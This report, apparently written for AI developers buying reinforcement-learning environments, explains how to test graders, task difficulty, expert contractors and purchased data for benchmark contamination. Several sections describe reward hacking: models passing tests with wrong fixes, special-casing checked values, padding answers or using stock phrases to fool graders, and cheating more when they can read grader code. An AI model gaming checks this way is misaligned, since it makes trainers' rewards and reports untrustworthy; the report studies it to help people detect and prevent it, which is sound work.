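A delivery usually includes instructions for each task, the starting files or software, the tools the model may use, a grader and often a reference solution. According to Barber and Denain, a copy of a spreadsheet program may come with hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one task.

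In *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)* (Latent Space, 2026), Auriel Wright, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, lists common faults in training environments. In one example, a sales agent uses a simulated customer database that returns old records when it is busy. The agent makes sensible decisions based on those records, loses reward for them and learns to avoid the correct procedure. A fault in any other part of the environment can do similar damage.

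| Part | Example of a fault | What the model may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | They omit a requirement that the grader checks | To avoid solutions that were correct |
| Starting files | They include a later version of the code with the bug already fixed | To look up the answer |
| Tools | The database returns old records | To avoid the correct procedure |
| Grader | It checks only whether a customer's ticket is marked as resolved | To close tickets without helping anyone |
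| Reset between attempts | Changes from one attempt remain in the next | To repeat actions that didn't earn the reward |
| Reference solution | It relies on facts that only the task's author knew | Nothing, if every attempt fails |

### Reward hacking

Closing a ticket without helping the customer is an example of reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the grader without doing the task. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because once a shortcut earns a reward, training makes it more likely.

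Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality. One founder said that checking for it takes "many many iterations".

Tasks that models can cheat on are common in public environments. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked three frontier models to cheat on 1,860 command-line tasks, and the models succeeded on 22% of them. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) tested 49 bug-fixing tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 found a fix that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference fix on 22% of them, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 58%. A supplier's claim that its tasks are hard to cheat on therefore means little unless the supplier names the model used to test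 them.

Both of those results come from models told to cheat. Rajan also checked 873 successful attempts that other researchers had used to train a coding model. AI reviewers judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes that the tests had accepted. One fix made an exception for the exact value that the test checked.

### Running the task and its reference solution

The easiest acceptance test is to run the reference solution repeatedly from a fresh start. Some runs should be simultaneous, because training may involve dozens of attempts at once and some faults appear only under load. If 60 runs finish without a crash, the buyer can be 95% confident that the crash rate is below about 5%. Wright says that an environment with a failure rate above 5% needs fixing before anyone attributes failures to the model.

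The software should record a crash separately from a failed attempt. Otherwise the training program will penalize the model for whatever it was doing when the environment broke. After each reset, engineers should also compare the files, database and running programs with their original state, since a program left running can change the restored files.

The reference solution has to pass the tests, but even in established benchmarks some don't. Rajan dropped one of the first 50 tasks because its reference fix failed in the test setup. Someone should also read the solution. In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, Bercovich (2026) advises reviewers to be suspicious of a solution that goes straight to the answer without any investigation, because the person who wrote it may have used knowledge that the model can't get.

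A grader can accept the reference solution and still reject other correct ones. OpenAI audited the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review of the later SWE-Bench Pro, estimated that about 30% of tasks were broken. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, and others accepted incomplete fixes.

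To find such faults, the buyer can ask a second expert to solve a sample of tasks from the instructions alone. If the grader rejects a correct answer, either the instructions or the grader needs changing.

### Submitting wrong and empty answers

The buyer should next submit answers that ought to fail: an empty file, the unchanged starting files, a confident claim that the task is finished, and a nearly correct solution. Centific, a data supplier, suggests asking the seller for the scores of an agent that does nothing and one that tries to cheat, but it is better for the buyer to run both agents itself.

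Empty answers are a serious test for language-model graders. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that single symbols or stock opening phrases fooled one older model, Llama-3-70B, 80.6% of the time on average, while OpenAI's o1 accepted them 6.0% of the time. In one training run with a weak grader, 94% of the answers from the model being trained eventually consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

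A more systematic way to test a grader is to alter the reference solution. *Gaia2* (2026) describes making some changes that keep the solution correct and others that make it wrong, then checking whether the grader accepts the correct versions and rejects the wrong ones. But a fixed set of altered solutions can't cover everything a model will try. During training on Gaia2's tasks, a model learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code until the grader wrongly passed them.

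The buyer should therefore also tell a strong model to earn the reward without doing the task, and then check whether the attempts that succeed actually cheated. Rajan withheld the reference fix from the model, but 31% of the model's supposed cheats turned out to be that same fix. Counting them as cheats would make the grader look worse than it is.

Suppliers can often repair a weak grader. Zeng and colleagues moved grading to a separate machine that received only the model's finished output. They then had one model, GPT-5.6-Luna, alternately search for remaining weaknesses and repair them. On 102 tasks, Claude Opus 5's success rate when it tried to cheat fell from 69.9% to 12.1%, while its success rate on honest attempts fell by only two percentage points. Opus still cheated successfully in 63.1% of attempts when it could read the grader's code, so the buyer should keep that code away from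 the model.

After every repair, the buyer has to run the correct solutions again. In Rajan's audit, 61.9% of the extra tests that a language model wrote to block cheating also rejected the reference fix.

### How grader errors turn into wrong rewards

Experts should mark a sample of model attempts as right or wrong without seeing the grader's verdicts. Comparing their marks with those verdicts shows how often the grader passes right attempts and how often it passes wrong ones.

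Suppose 20 of 100 attempts are right, and the grader passes 95% of right attempts and 10% of wrong ones. It rewards 19 right attempts and eight wrong ones, so about 30% of the rewards go to wrong attempts. In general, this share is

(1 − p)f ÷ [pt + (1 − p)f]

where p is the share of attempts that are right, t is the share of right attempts that pass, and f is the share of wrong attempts that pass.

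| Right attempts passed | Wrong attempts passed | Rewards going to wrong attempts, if 20% are right | If 5% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 30% | 67% |
| 95% | 2% | 8% | 29% |
| 60% | 2% | 12% | 39% |

When the same grader is used on harder tasks, a much larger share of the answers it passes are wrong, because more of the attempts are wrong to begin with. A stricter grader that rejects 40% of right answers can still be more accurate than a lenient one in the answers it rewards.

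Graders also differ in the kinds of errors they make. On one set of mathematics problems that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and passed no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones.

How much these errors matter depends on whether the model can learn to cause them. If they are random, training can still work as long as t is greater than f, according to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), though it is usually slower. Errors the model can trigger are much worse. In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, a grader wrongly accepted any arithmetic answer that contained the word "python", and the trained model's accuracy was 0.6% instead of 85.6%.

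Loose tests don't always do such damage. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi report that flaws in the tests for a set of simple programming problems raised the reward during training by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on separate tests by only 0.20. The buyer should therefore check whether the wrongly passed attempts share a phrase or a trick, because the model will probably learn it if they do.

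Experts may also disagree with the grader because its criteria are poor. In *Your Rubric Was Written by Someone Who Has Never Done the Job*, Wright criticises criteria that check only whether a legal contract has the expected sections. A practising lawyer would ask whether the indemnity clause enforceably limits liability and whether the payment terms are ambiguous. A model trained on such criteria will write contracts that look right only to non-lawyers.

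A grader can also be too strict, accepting only one exact figure where several are defensible. AI Engineer's *RL Environments and Simulators* describes how experts independently redid the biological analyses in a benchmark called SpatialBench and got different numbers because they made different, reasonable choices of method.

### Is the difficulty useful?

Reinforcement learning needs attempts at the same task to get different scores, so several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One said a developer might drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. A few tasks that no model can pass yet are still worth having, because the model may learn to solve them later.

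The buyer needs enough attempts to tell a hard task from an impossible one. A task with a true pass rate of 2% has an 85% chance of no successes in eight attempts, but only 27% in 64. In *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, Sean Cai, who advises data suppliers, says that a task with no successes in 200 attempts is a benchmark and not a training target. If no attempt passes, a second expert should try the task to find out whether it is possible.

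On Mechanize's assumptions, each attempt at a task costs $7.50, so testing the difficulty of 2,000 tasks with 64 attempts each would cost $960,000, nearly half the price of the $2m order. The buyer could instead start with eight attempts per task, which would cost $120,000, and run more only on tasks that the model always passed or always failed.

The buyer has to check the grader before measuring difficulty. If a grader passes 10% of wrong attempts, an impossible task will appear to have a 10% pass rate and look ideal for training.

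### Reading recorded attempts

The last test is to read the complete record of a sample of attempts, including the model's actions and the environment's responses. A final score can't reveal how the model earned it. Wright's checklist in *You never spend time with your model and we can ALL tell* includes these questions:

- Did the model earn its score, or did it use a shortcut?
- Could a person solve the task with the same information?
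- Did the model lose marks because of a fault in the environment?
- Do several attempts get stuck at the same point?

She needs about 90 minutes to read ten attempts, so 100 would take 15 hours. Bercovich, too, recommends studying failures to see whether the task was hard or unfair. In one case, GPT-5 kept opening a text editor that it couldn't operate.

Successful attempts at hard tasks deserve the closest reading, because a single attempt wrongly marked as a pass can have a large effect on training. GRPO, a common training method, subtracts the task's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. Each pass gets a value of 1 if half the attempts pass, but about 7.9 if only one of 64 does.

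*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) tested this idea on small models that were already cheating in about a quarter of their attempts. Checking the tasks with the lowest pass rates first, and penalising the cheats, nearly eliminated cheating on programming problems within about ten training steps. Checking tasks in random order left the cheating rate at 36% or more, even with about twice as many checks. A buyer can therefore keep checking after delivery without reading everything. In a simpler experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), checking a quarter of the accepted answers brought accuracy to 95.2%, compared with 97.2% from checking them all.

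### Checking the experts

Many purchased tasks depend on the judgment of people the buyer never meets. The news site ifeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) follows a writer whom Mercor recruited through an interview with an AI. Mercor also required a background check and monitoring software on the writer's computer. The company says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

For lawyers and doctors, the buyer can check a sample of names against public professional registers. It should also confirm that the person who passed the interview is the one doing the work. A short live conversation about a recent task is a good way to do this.

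Having two experts mark the same items shows how much the marks depend on the marker. Suppose two lawyers each pass 70% of 100 answers and agree on 80. By chance alone, they would be expected to agree on 58, because 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or 0.52. This is only moderate agreement, but the cause may be vague criteria rather than careless marking. The lawyers should discuss the 20 disagreements before anyone removes those answers.

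A contractor quoted in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) said they rated answers at random or deliberately chose the worst. To catch people who aren't trying, the supplier mixes in hidden control questions, which have known answers and look like ordinary work. With ten yes-or-no controls and a pass mark of eight, someone guessing has a 5% chance of passing, while someone who is right 95% of the time has a 99% chance.

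### Finding work written by chatbots

Control questions are much less useful for catching contractors who use chatbots, because a chatbot can often answer them. When such work passes screening, the developer pays an expert's rate for text it could have generated itself, and its model may learn the chatbot's mistakes.

Cox reports that suppliers have dismissed several contractors on OpenAI projects for using language models to do their work. Mercor says its contracts strictly prohibit this. Nobody has published a reliable rate of such use in expert work. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found signs of chatbot use in under 10% of responses on the survey platform Prolific and over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Respondents earned $1.25 for a five-minute survey, so these figures are weak evidence about lawyers. The gap between the platforms does suggest that chatbot use depends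 heavily on how a supplier recruits.

In June 2026, Epoch AI tested three commercial AI-text detectors on passages of about 500 words. They missed at most 1% of the text that models wrote from a simple prompt. Two of them wrongly flagged none of 495 human passages, and the third, Originality.ai, flagged 4% of them. An internal document that Cox obtained bars reviewers of contractors' work from using detection software because it is "not reliable", which is too pessimistic about plain chatbot text.

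Contractors who try to hide their chatbot use are much harder to catch. When Epoch AI gave the models five passages by an author to imitate, the detectors missed 10–18% of the imitations, and 24–29% of those in scientific writing. Rewriting tools are even better at evading detection. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that putting text through one lowered the average score from the detector Pangram to 0.03–0.04. Short comments are also harder to check because commercial detectors lose accuracy below 50 words, according to Chicago Booth.

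General-purpose models can now detect AI-written text too. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found that the best ones match Pangram, where one of the researchers works. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents, against $376 for Pangram. The models can also judge whether the ideas came from an AI, which matters if a contractor rewrites a chatbot's answer in their own words. Claude Fable 5.2 spotted AI ideas in 98% of such texts, but Gemini 4 Argon in only 30%. The test used stories, so results for legal or medical answers may differ.

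A single flag is weak evidence against a contractor. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of human-written items, an honest contractor who submits 50 has a 22% chance of at least one flag. Six flags in 50 would be very unlikely to happen by chance, unless the detector wrongly flags that person's writing style more often than most.

Records of how someone wrote a text are often more useful for detecting chatbot use than the text itself. Xu and Malkin found copying and pasting to be a fairly reliable sign of it. The buyer can ask the supplier for editing histories, look for long answers pasted in all at once, and ask the contractor to explain them. A contractor can avoid leaving this evidence by retyping the answer, but that takes time. Blocking pasting altogether is less attractive because it lowered response quality on Mechanical Turk.

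The rules should specify which tools contractors may use. A doctor who corrects grammar with software has still supplied a medical judgment, and the buyer will lose good contributors if it bans this along with answers written entirely by AI.

### Buying or building in-house

Developers can avoid some of these checks by building tasks themselves. Barber and Denain's interviewees gave three reasons for doing so: avoiding the supplier's margin, keeping training plans secret, and using the developer's own expertise in fields such as AI research. A large supplier's main advantage is that it can staff a project quickly.

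Most public advice on whether to use full-time specialists or occasional contractors comes from people with a commercial interest in the choice. In *Sweatshop data is over*, Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) argue that full-time specialists make better environments. They wrote it for Mechanize, which sells environments and was hiring engineers to build them. Their argument is plausible for tasks that take months to design, but they offer no comparison of the two methods.

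Cai says leading developers had begun to prefer raw data by January 2026 because newer suppliers' environments were so poor. He also criticizes the incentives of suppliers that write a test, sell data that improves scores on it, and make the test harder if models already do well. He offers consulting to suppliers that want to improve, so he gains if buyers become more demanding. But Wright, who has been on the buying side, makes similar complaints about quality.

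A buyer can use its own test results to compare the cost of buying tasks with the cost of making them in-house. Suppose an in-house engineer costs $400,000 a year and makes 200 good tasks, or $2,000 per task. A purchased task costs $1,000 plus $200 for testing. If the buyer gets no refund for bad tasks, buying is cheaper as long as fewer than 40% of purchased tasks fail, since $1,200 ÷ 0.6 = $2,000.

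Cai reports that some developers build the environment themselves and ask suppliers only for the experts' work that goes into it. This keeps the grader, where a mistake does the most damage, under the developer's control.

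## How benchmark questions reach purchased data and what they do to scores

A task can pass every acceptance test and still be an unrecognized benchmark question, because a good test question also makes a good training task. The supplier may not know that its data is contaminated.

### How the questions get in

In *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe how new public benchmarks quickly turn up in code repositories, discussion forums and other datasets. A supplier that scrapes a mathematics forum will collect test questions that users posted for discussion, often with the answers underneath.

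Other benchmarks use material that was public from the start. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are bugs that programmers had already fixed in open-source projects, so a crawl of GitHub may include the solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 prompted three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the instructions for some tasks. For one task, Gemini 3 Flash produced the fix with the right line numbers from the task ID alone.

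Public datasets sometimes include a benchmark's test split, the questions reserved for testing models. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in the reinforcement learning data of the open model Olmo 3. Olmo 3's developers had tried to remove benchmark questions but missed these, and have since fixed the error. A supplier that repackaged the earlier version of the data would have passed the puzzles on to its customers.

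Synthetic data can turn one leaked benchmark question into many. If a supplier asks a language model for 50 variations on each problem in a starting set, and the set contains a benchmark question, the buyer receives 50 versions of that question. A contractor who is paid per question and short of ideas may also write variations by hand, changing the names and numbers in a benchmark question they remember.

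Some suppliers deliberately model their tasks on benchmarks. Chakra, which sells training tasks, compares benchmarks to the SAT and environments to books of practice tests. Barber and Denain say that Prime Intellect, which runs a public hub for environments, has offered bounties for ones based on prominent benchmarks. Suppliers have an incentive to do this because developers advertise their benchmark scores and will pay for data that raises them.

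### Suppliers that also publish benchmarks

Mercor publishes the APEX benchmarks and has access to their unreleased questions, according to Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*. The software company Tessl reports that researchers at Scale AI created SWE-bench Pro, which has public, held-out and commercial parts. Scale still holds some data contracts, according to SemiAnalysis.

There are good reasons for the overlap. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought people who create widely used benchmarks are probably the best at building training tasks. Many jobs also lack tests. Across 29 benchmarks, Mercor found that only 208 of 923 US occupations had a task with at least five test questions.

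A supplier can leak a hidden test without copying any files if the same experts write both the test and the training data. A buyer should ask which benchmarks the supplier and its contractors have worked on, and give little weight to a gain on the supplier's own test.

A fast rise in scores doesn't prove that a benchmark has leaked. OpenAI reports that frontier models went from passing 23.3% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks to 80.3% in eight months. But models also became much better at programming in that time. OpenAI had earlier tested SWE-bench Pro for leaks and found fewer and milder cases than in SWE-bench Verified.

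### Where contamination ends and practice begins

Suppose a test asks how long an empty tank takes to reach 180 litres if it gains 12 litres a minute and leaks 3. The answer is 20 minutes. Training data could help a model answer this question in several ways.

| Training data | Example | Usual view |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The question, word for word | Contamination |
| Paraphrase | The same problem about a leaking bath | Contamination |
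| Translation | The question in Arabic | Contamination |
| Leaked answer | An answer key that gives 20 minutes for this question | Contamination |
| Leaked method | A hint that this question requires subtracting the leak first | Contamination |
| Same template | A 240-litre tank with different rates | Disputed |
| Practice on the skill | A textbook chapter on rates | Legitimate |

Translated benchmark questions are easy to overlook because they share almost no words with the originals. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) reports training four models on test material in Arabic. The clearest effects were on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, but the models given Arabic material also received more training in total, which may explain part of the difference.

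Training on one half of a benchmark can raise scores on the other half. Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, trained a Mistral model on questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, repeating each one three times. It answered 98% of those questions correctly, against 29% for a model trained without them. On TruthfulQA questions it hadn't seen, it scored 86%, against 27% for the other model. The same experiment with MMLU raised accuracy on unseen questions only from 41% to 48%, perhaps because MMLU's questions have less in common.

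The dispute is about data that teaches exactly what a test measures. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question, even if the item is more general. By this definition, Olmo 3's training data contains duplicates of every question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of 76% of the CodeForces competition problems they checked. But one of those MBPP exercises is to flatten a nested list, which most programmers learn to do, and a coding corpus that left it out would be worse.

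A broader objection is that developers may reasonably want every common task in the training data. A buyer that wants a model to prepare invoices, for example, should train it on invoices. The buyer then needs to know whether the model also improves on new tests of the same skill that nobody used to create the data.

A control benchmark, a second test of the same skill, helps answer this. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten MBPP exercises, its score on HumanEval, another Python test, rose from 55% to 67%, so the model had probably learned something useful. Training on rewritten questions from MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, raised its accuracy on unseen MuSR questions from 66% to about 87% but didn't help with a separate set of detective puzzles. The model scored close to chance on the puzzles throughout, so this is only weak evidence that the gain was limited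 to MuSR. A control is useful only if the model can already answer a fair share of its questions.

### How much exposure raises scores

The effect of a leak is hard to measure after the fact because leaked questions may also be easier than others. Singh (2026) avoided this problem in *LeakScale* by using 2,048 new programming tasks. Each has four possible answers, and the right one depends on an invented fact that the model cannot work out. For each combination of model and programming language, Singh trained two adapters (small sets of extra weights), gave each the facts for half the tasks, and compared them on every task. Any consistent difference must therefore come from exposure to the facts.

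Exposure raised accuracy by 3.22 to 10.66 percentage points from about 25%, the level expected from guessing. The gain was 3.21 to 10.31 points when Singh reworded the tasks, and 2.80 to 5.60 when Singh also renamed the data fields. This is good evidence that exposure raises scores, but a poor guide to how much an ordinary leak would raise them. The adapters were trained on each fact 64 times shortly before the test, and Singh then applied them at less than half strength.

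Repetition and model size both influence how much benchmark questions in the training data affect a model's score. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues trained models from scratch on data with questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks scattered through it. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per weight.

| Model size | Accuracy on unseen questions | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 32 times | Seen 144 times |
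|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million weights | 42% | 48% | 57% | 81% | 96% |
| 774 million | 49% | 65% | 81% | 93% | 96% |
| 1.6 billion | 52% | 68% | 82% | 92% | 95% |

Four repetitions raised the smallest model's score by 6 points and the largest model's by 16. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports the same pattern in machine translation, where leaked tests raised scores more for a model with 8 billion weights than for one with 1 billion.

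Models need more repetition to memorise a full written solution than a multiple-choice answer. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) added up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of competition problems, to the training data of models with up to 344 million weights. Ten copies made little difference, but about 100 brought the score close to its maximum. The gain disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

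That seems to conflict with Singh's results, where the gain persisted after the questions were reworded. The likely explanation is that Schaeffer and colleagues' models were too small to do any competition mathematics, so they could only reproduce memorised answers. A larger model can recognise a reworded question and apply what it learned from the original.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tried to reproduce a realistic leak. They estimated that about four in 10,000 of Olmo 3's training examples duplicate any given MBPP question, then trained three models of 7 to 9 billion weights on data that included rewritten questions from half of MuSR, each at that rate. These models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than models trained without the rewritten questions. The total leak was large, however, because 125 questions leaked at once and made up 5% of all the training examples. For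 Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained without the rewritten questions got worse during training.

### When the effect fades and returns

The score gain from leaked questions can fade if a model is trained further on new text. Bordt and colleagues trained OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on several benchmarks four times each, which raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. After another 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, leaving about two points. In a model with 124 million weights, training on enough new text removed the effect of even 144 repetitions.

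Later training can restore some of the advantage a model gained from contamination. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, put five copies of two test sets near the start of 25 billion tokens of further pretraining. By the end of that pretraining, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. After fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on data without the test questions, most of the contaminated models again led by roughly two to four points. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, a two-point gap between two models could easily be chance, so the consistency across models is better evidence than any single result.

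The advantage appeared only on the leaked tests after fine-tuning, but it extended to other tests after reinforcement learning, which suggests that the models had learned something more general. However, the second mathematics test, GSMPlus, consists of altered GSM8K questions, so it is hardly independent of GSM8K.

The risk therefore depends on when in training a developer uses the purchased data. A few test questions early in a pretraining run of trillions of tokens may do little harm. Expert-written tasks usually go into post-training, where little new text follows to dilute them.

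### What a leak does to a score and a purchase

Suppose 6% of a test's questions have leaked, and a model answers 60% of unseen questions and 95% of leaked ones correctly. Its score is 0.94 × 60% + 0.06 × 95% = 62.1%, which is 2.1 points too high. In general, the inflation equals the leaked share times the difference between the two accuracies, here 0.06 × 35 points. On a test of 500 questions, the score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so nobody would notice the leak from the score alone.

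An error of that size can easily lead a buyer to choose the wrong supplier. Suppose the model scores 60% before the buyer tries data from two suppliers. Supplier A's data raises accuracy on unseen questions to 61% but contains 6% of the test questions, so the buyer measures 63.0%. Supplier B's clean data raises accuracy to 62%. The buyer chooses A and gets half the improvement that B's data would have given. If each point is worth $400,000, the buyer also values A's data at $1.2m instead of $400,000.

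Benchmark questions in purchased data can raise a model's scores and lead the developer to overrate it. Training the model with and without the data doesn't reveal the mistake. A developer that overrates its model's coding may then stop buying coding tasks and spend the money on a skill that needs it less.

### Checking a trained model

One way to look for contamination in a trained model is to compare its scores on the original questions with its scores on new ones of similar difficulty. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite an experiment in which some model families were up to 13% less accurate on a private imitation of GSM8K than on the original.

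The new questions may be harder, so the buyer should also test a model that finished training before the benchmark came out. Small leaks are hard to find this way. With 1,000 old and 1,000 new questions, only a gap of more than about four points is unlikely to be due to chance, so the 2.1-point inflation above would go unnoticed.

Rewording the old questions is cheaper but less reliable, since a model may still benefit from having seen the originals. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (Sun, Zhan and Gales, 2026) reports that neither paraphrasing questions nor shuffling their answer choices did much to make a contaminated model respond like a clean one.

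Another group of tests uses the probability that the model gives to each token of a question. Text from the training data tends to get higher probabilities, but so does any text that is easy to predict. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, offer a way round this called CoDeC:

1. Measure the average log-probability the model gives to the tokens of one benchmark question.
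2. Put another question from the same benchmark in front of it and measure again.
3. Note whether the probability fell.
4. Repeat this for every question. The CoDeC score is the share of questions for which it fell.

The extra question usually helps a model on an unfamiliar benchmark by showing it the style. If the model has trained on the benchmark, the extra question adds little and can disrupt its recall. The score is the percentage of questions for which the probability falls, so a fall on 850 of 1,000 questions gives a score of 85%.

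In tests on models with known training data, the method gave a dataset the model had trained on a higher score than one it hadn't in 99.9% of comparisons, versus 75.7% for a simpler test based on average probability. This may overstate the method's accuracy, because many of the training datasets were large collections such as scientific papers, while the unseen ones included benchmarks and news. But fine-tuning a model on a dataset also raised that dataset's score above 90%, which differences between datasets are less likely to explain.

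Zawalski and colleagues treat a contamination score above 80% as a warning. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60%, so it helps to compare several models on the same benchmark. A high score doesn't prove that the model saw the test, because training on similar questions can have the same effect. About 100 questions are enough for a stable estimate. The method needs token probabilities, which a developer can always get from its own model.

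Reinforcement learning makes contamination harder to detect. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on questions from six benchmarks, which raised its average score by 8.8 points over clean fine-tuning. The best of ten detection methods then scored 89% at distinguishing seen from unseen questions, on a scale where 50% is guessing. After brief reinforcement learning on clean data, the methods generally did worse, but the model still scored about five points more than one that had never seen the questions. When the leak came in the final stage of training, most methods did little better than guessing, partly because the model had also become more confident about similar questions it hadn't seen.

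CoDeC also depends on token probabilities, so it may have the same problem. Developers have an advantage over outsiders because they keep copies of a model from different points in training. They can run CoDeC before and after adding the purchased data, and before reinforcement learning starts. A low score still can't rule out a leak, so buyers have good reason to search the data itself before training on it.

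### Keeping private tests

The best protection for a purchasing decision is a test that no supplier has seen. The buyer's staff or specialists it hires directly can write the test, but a firm that sells the buyer training data should not. The questions should come from unpublished material. GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, has tasks that experts wrote privately, and it uses trained reviewers to grade the answers. OpenAI acknowledges that this approach takes a lot of resources.

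The test also has to stay private while the buyer uses it. The buyer should run it on its own machines, keep it away from the teams that assemble training data, and never send it to a supplier for marking or to show what the model gets wrong. A supplier needs some feedback, but it can write new tasks from a general description, such as "the model makes mistakes when it combines several spreadsheets", without seeing the questions.

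Each test file should contain a canary string, a unique run of random characters that lets data filters recognise the file and remove it. If the string turns up in a supplier's delivery, the buyer knows the test has leaked. Its absence proves little, since anyone copying the questions may leave it out.

Al-Lawati and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily verify results on private tests, and that replacing questions regularly makes scores harder to compare over time. They suggest publishing benchmarks as a model's internal calculations instead of text, so that other models could answer the questions but not train on them, though this is still a proposal. But a buyer using a private test to choose data doesn't need outsiders to verify the results, and it can keep scores comparable by carrying some old questions into each new version.

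Reusing a private test to choose among datasets can also exaggerate the best one's gain, even if the questions never leak. If a buyer tries 20 useless datasets and each measured gain has a standard error of one point, the best will appear, on average, to raise the score by about 1.9 points through luck alone. The buyer should keep a second private test, use it only on datasets the buyer is about to purchase, and base the price on that result.

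## Searching a dataset for benchmark questions

Matching words is the cheapest way to search purchased data for benchmark questions, and it finds copies. Finding paraphrases and translations usually takes a language model, which costs so much more per comparison that buyers can run it only on a shortlist.

A typical search has eight steps:

1. List the benchmarks the buyer uses or may use later, including its private tests.
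2. Normalise the text, for example by removing capitals, punctuation and line breaks.
3. Build an index of the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) in the benchmark questions.
4. Look up each training item's n-grams in the index to find candidates.
5. Score how much of a question each candidate contains.
6. Review the borderline cases.
7. Remove the contaminated items and log each removal.
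8. Report the results for each source and each benchmark.

The list should specify which part of each benchmark to search for, because many benchmarks include practice questions that developers may train on. Ettinger and colleagues searched for every part because they also measured their models on some of the practice questions. For the reading test DROP, this meant removing more than 60,000 training examples. A buyer that measures models only on the test questions can keep the practice ones.

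### Matching one question by hand

The question "An empty tank gains 12 litres a minute and leaks 3. How long until it holds 180 litres?" has 18 words, so it contains 18 − 8 + 1 = 11 runs of eight words, or 8-grams. The first is "an empty tank gains 12 litres a minute", and the second is "empty tank gains 12 litres a minute and".

Suppose an American website copied the question but spelled "litres" as "liters". The longest unbroken match is now 11 words, from "a minute" to "180", and it contains four of the 8-grams. The table compares this copy with three other texts.

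| Text in the training data | Shared 5-grams, out of 14 | Shared 8-grams, out of 11 | Shared 13-grams, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 14 | 11 | 6 |
| Copy with American spelling | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| A different problem that begins "An empty tank gains 12 litres an hour" | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "A bath fills at 12 litres a minute but loses 3 through the plug. When will it contain 180?" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

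A search for 13-grams misses the American copy. A search for 5-grams finds it but also flags the different problem, unless the threshold requires more than two matches. Searches at all three lengths miss the bath question, a paraphrase with the same answer, because its longest match is "12 litres a minute". A search for 4-grams would find it, along with every other text that contains those four words.

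The result also depends on whether the score counts the matching n-grams or the words inside them, two methods that *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) compares. The American copy shares 36% of the question's 8-grams, but those cover 11 of its 18 words, or 61%. A rule that removes anything above half would keep the copy if it counted 8-grams and remove it if it counted words. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the method used for Meta's Llama 2 lets a match continue past a few differing words, so a single match could include the words on both sides of "liters".

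Some test items are too short for this kind of search. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) notes that many sentences in SST-2, which tests whether a model can classify text as positive or negative, have fewer than eight words. If a short item matches thousands of harmless documents, dropping the item from the test loses less data than deleting the documents. *Hubble* (2025), which presents a set of models for studying memorisation, took this approach with its short test items.

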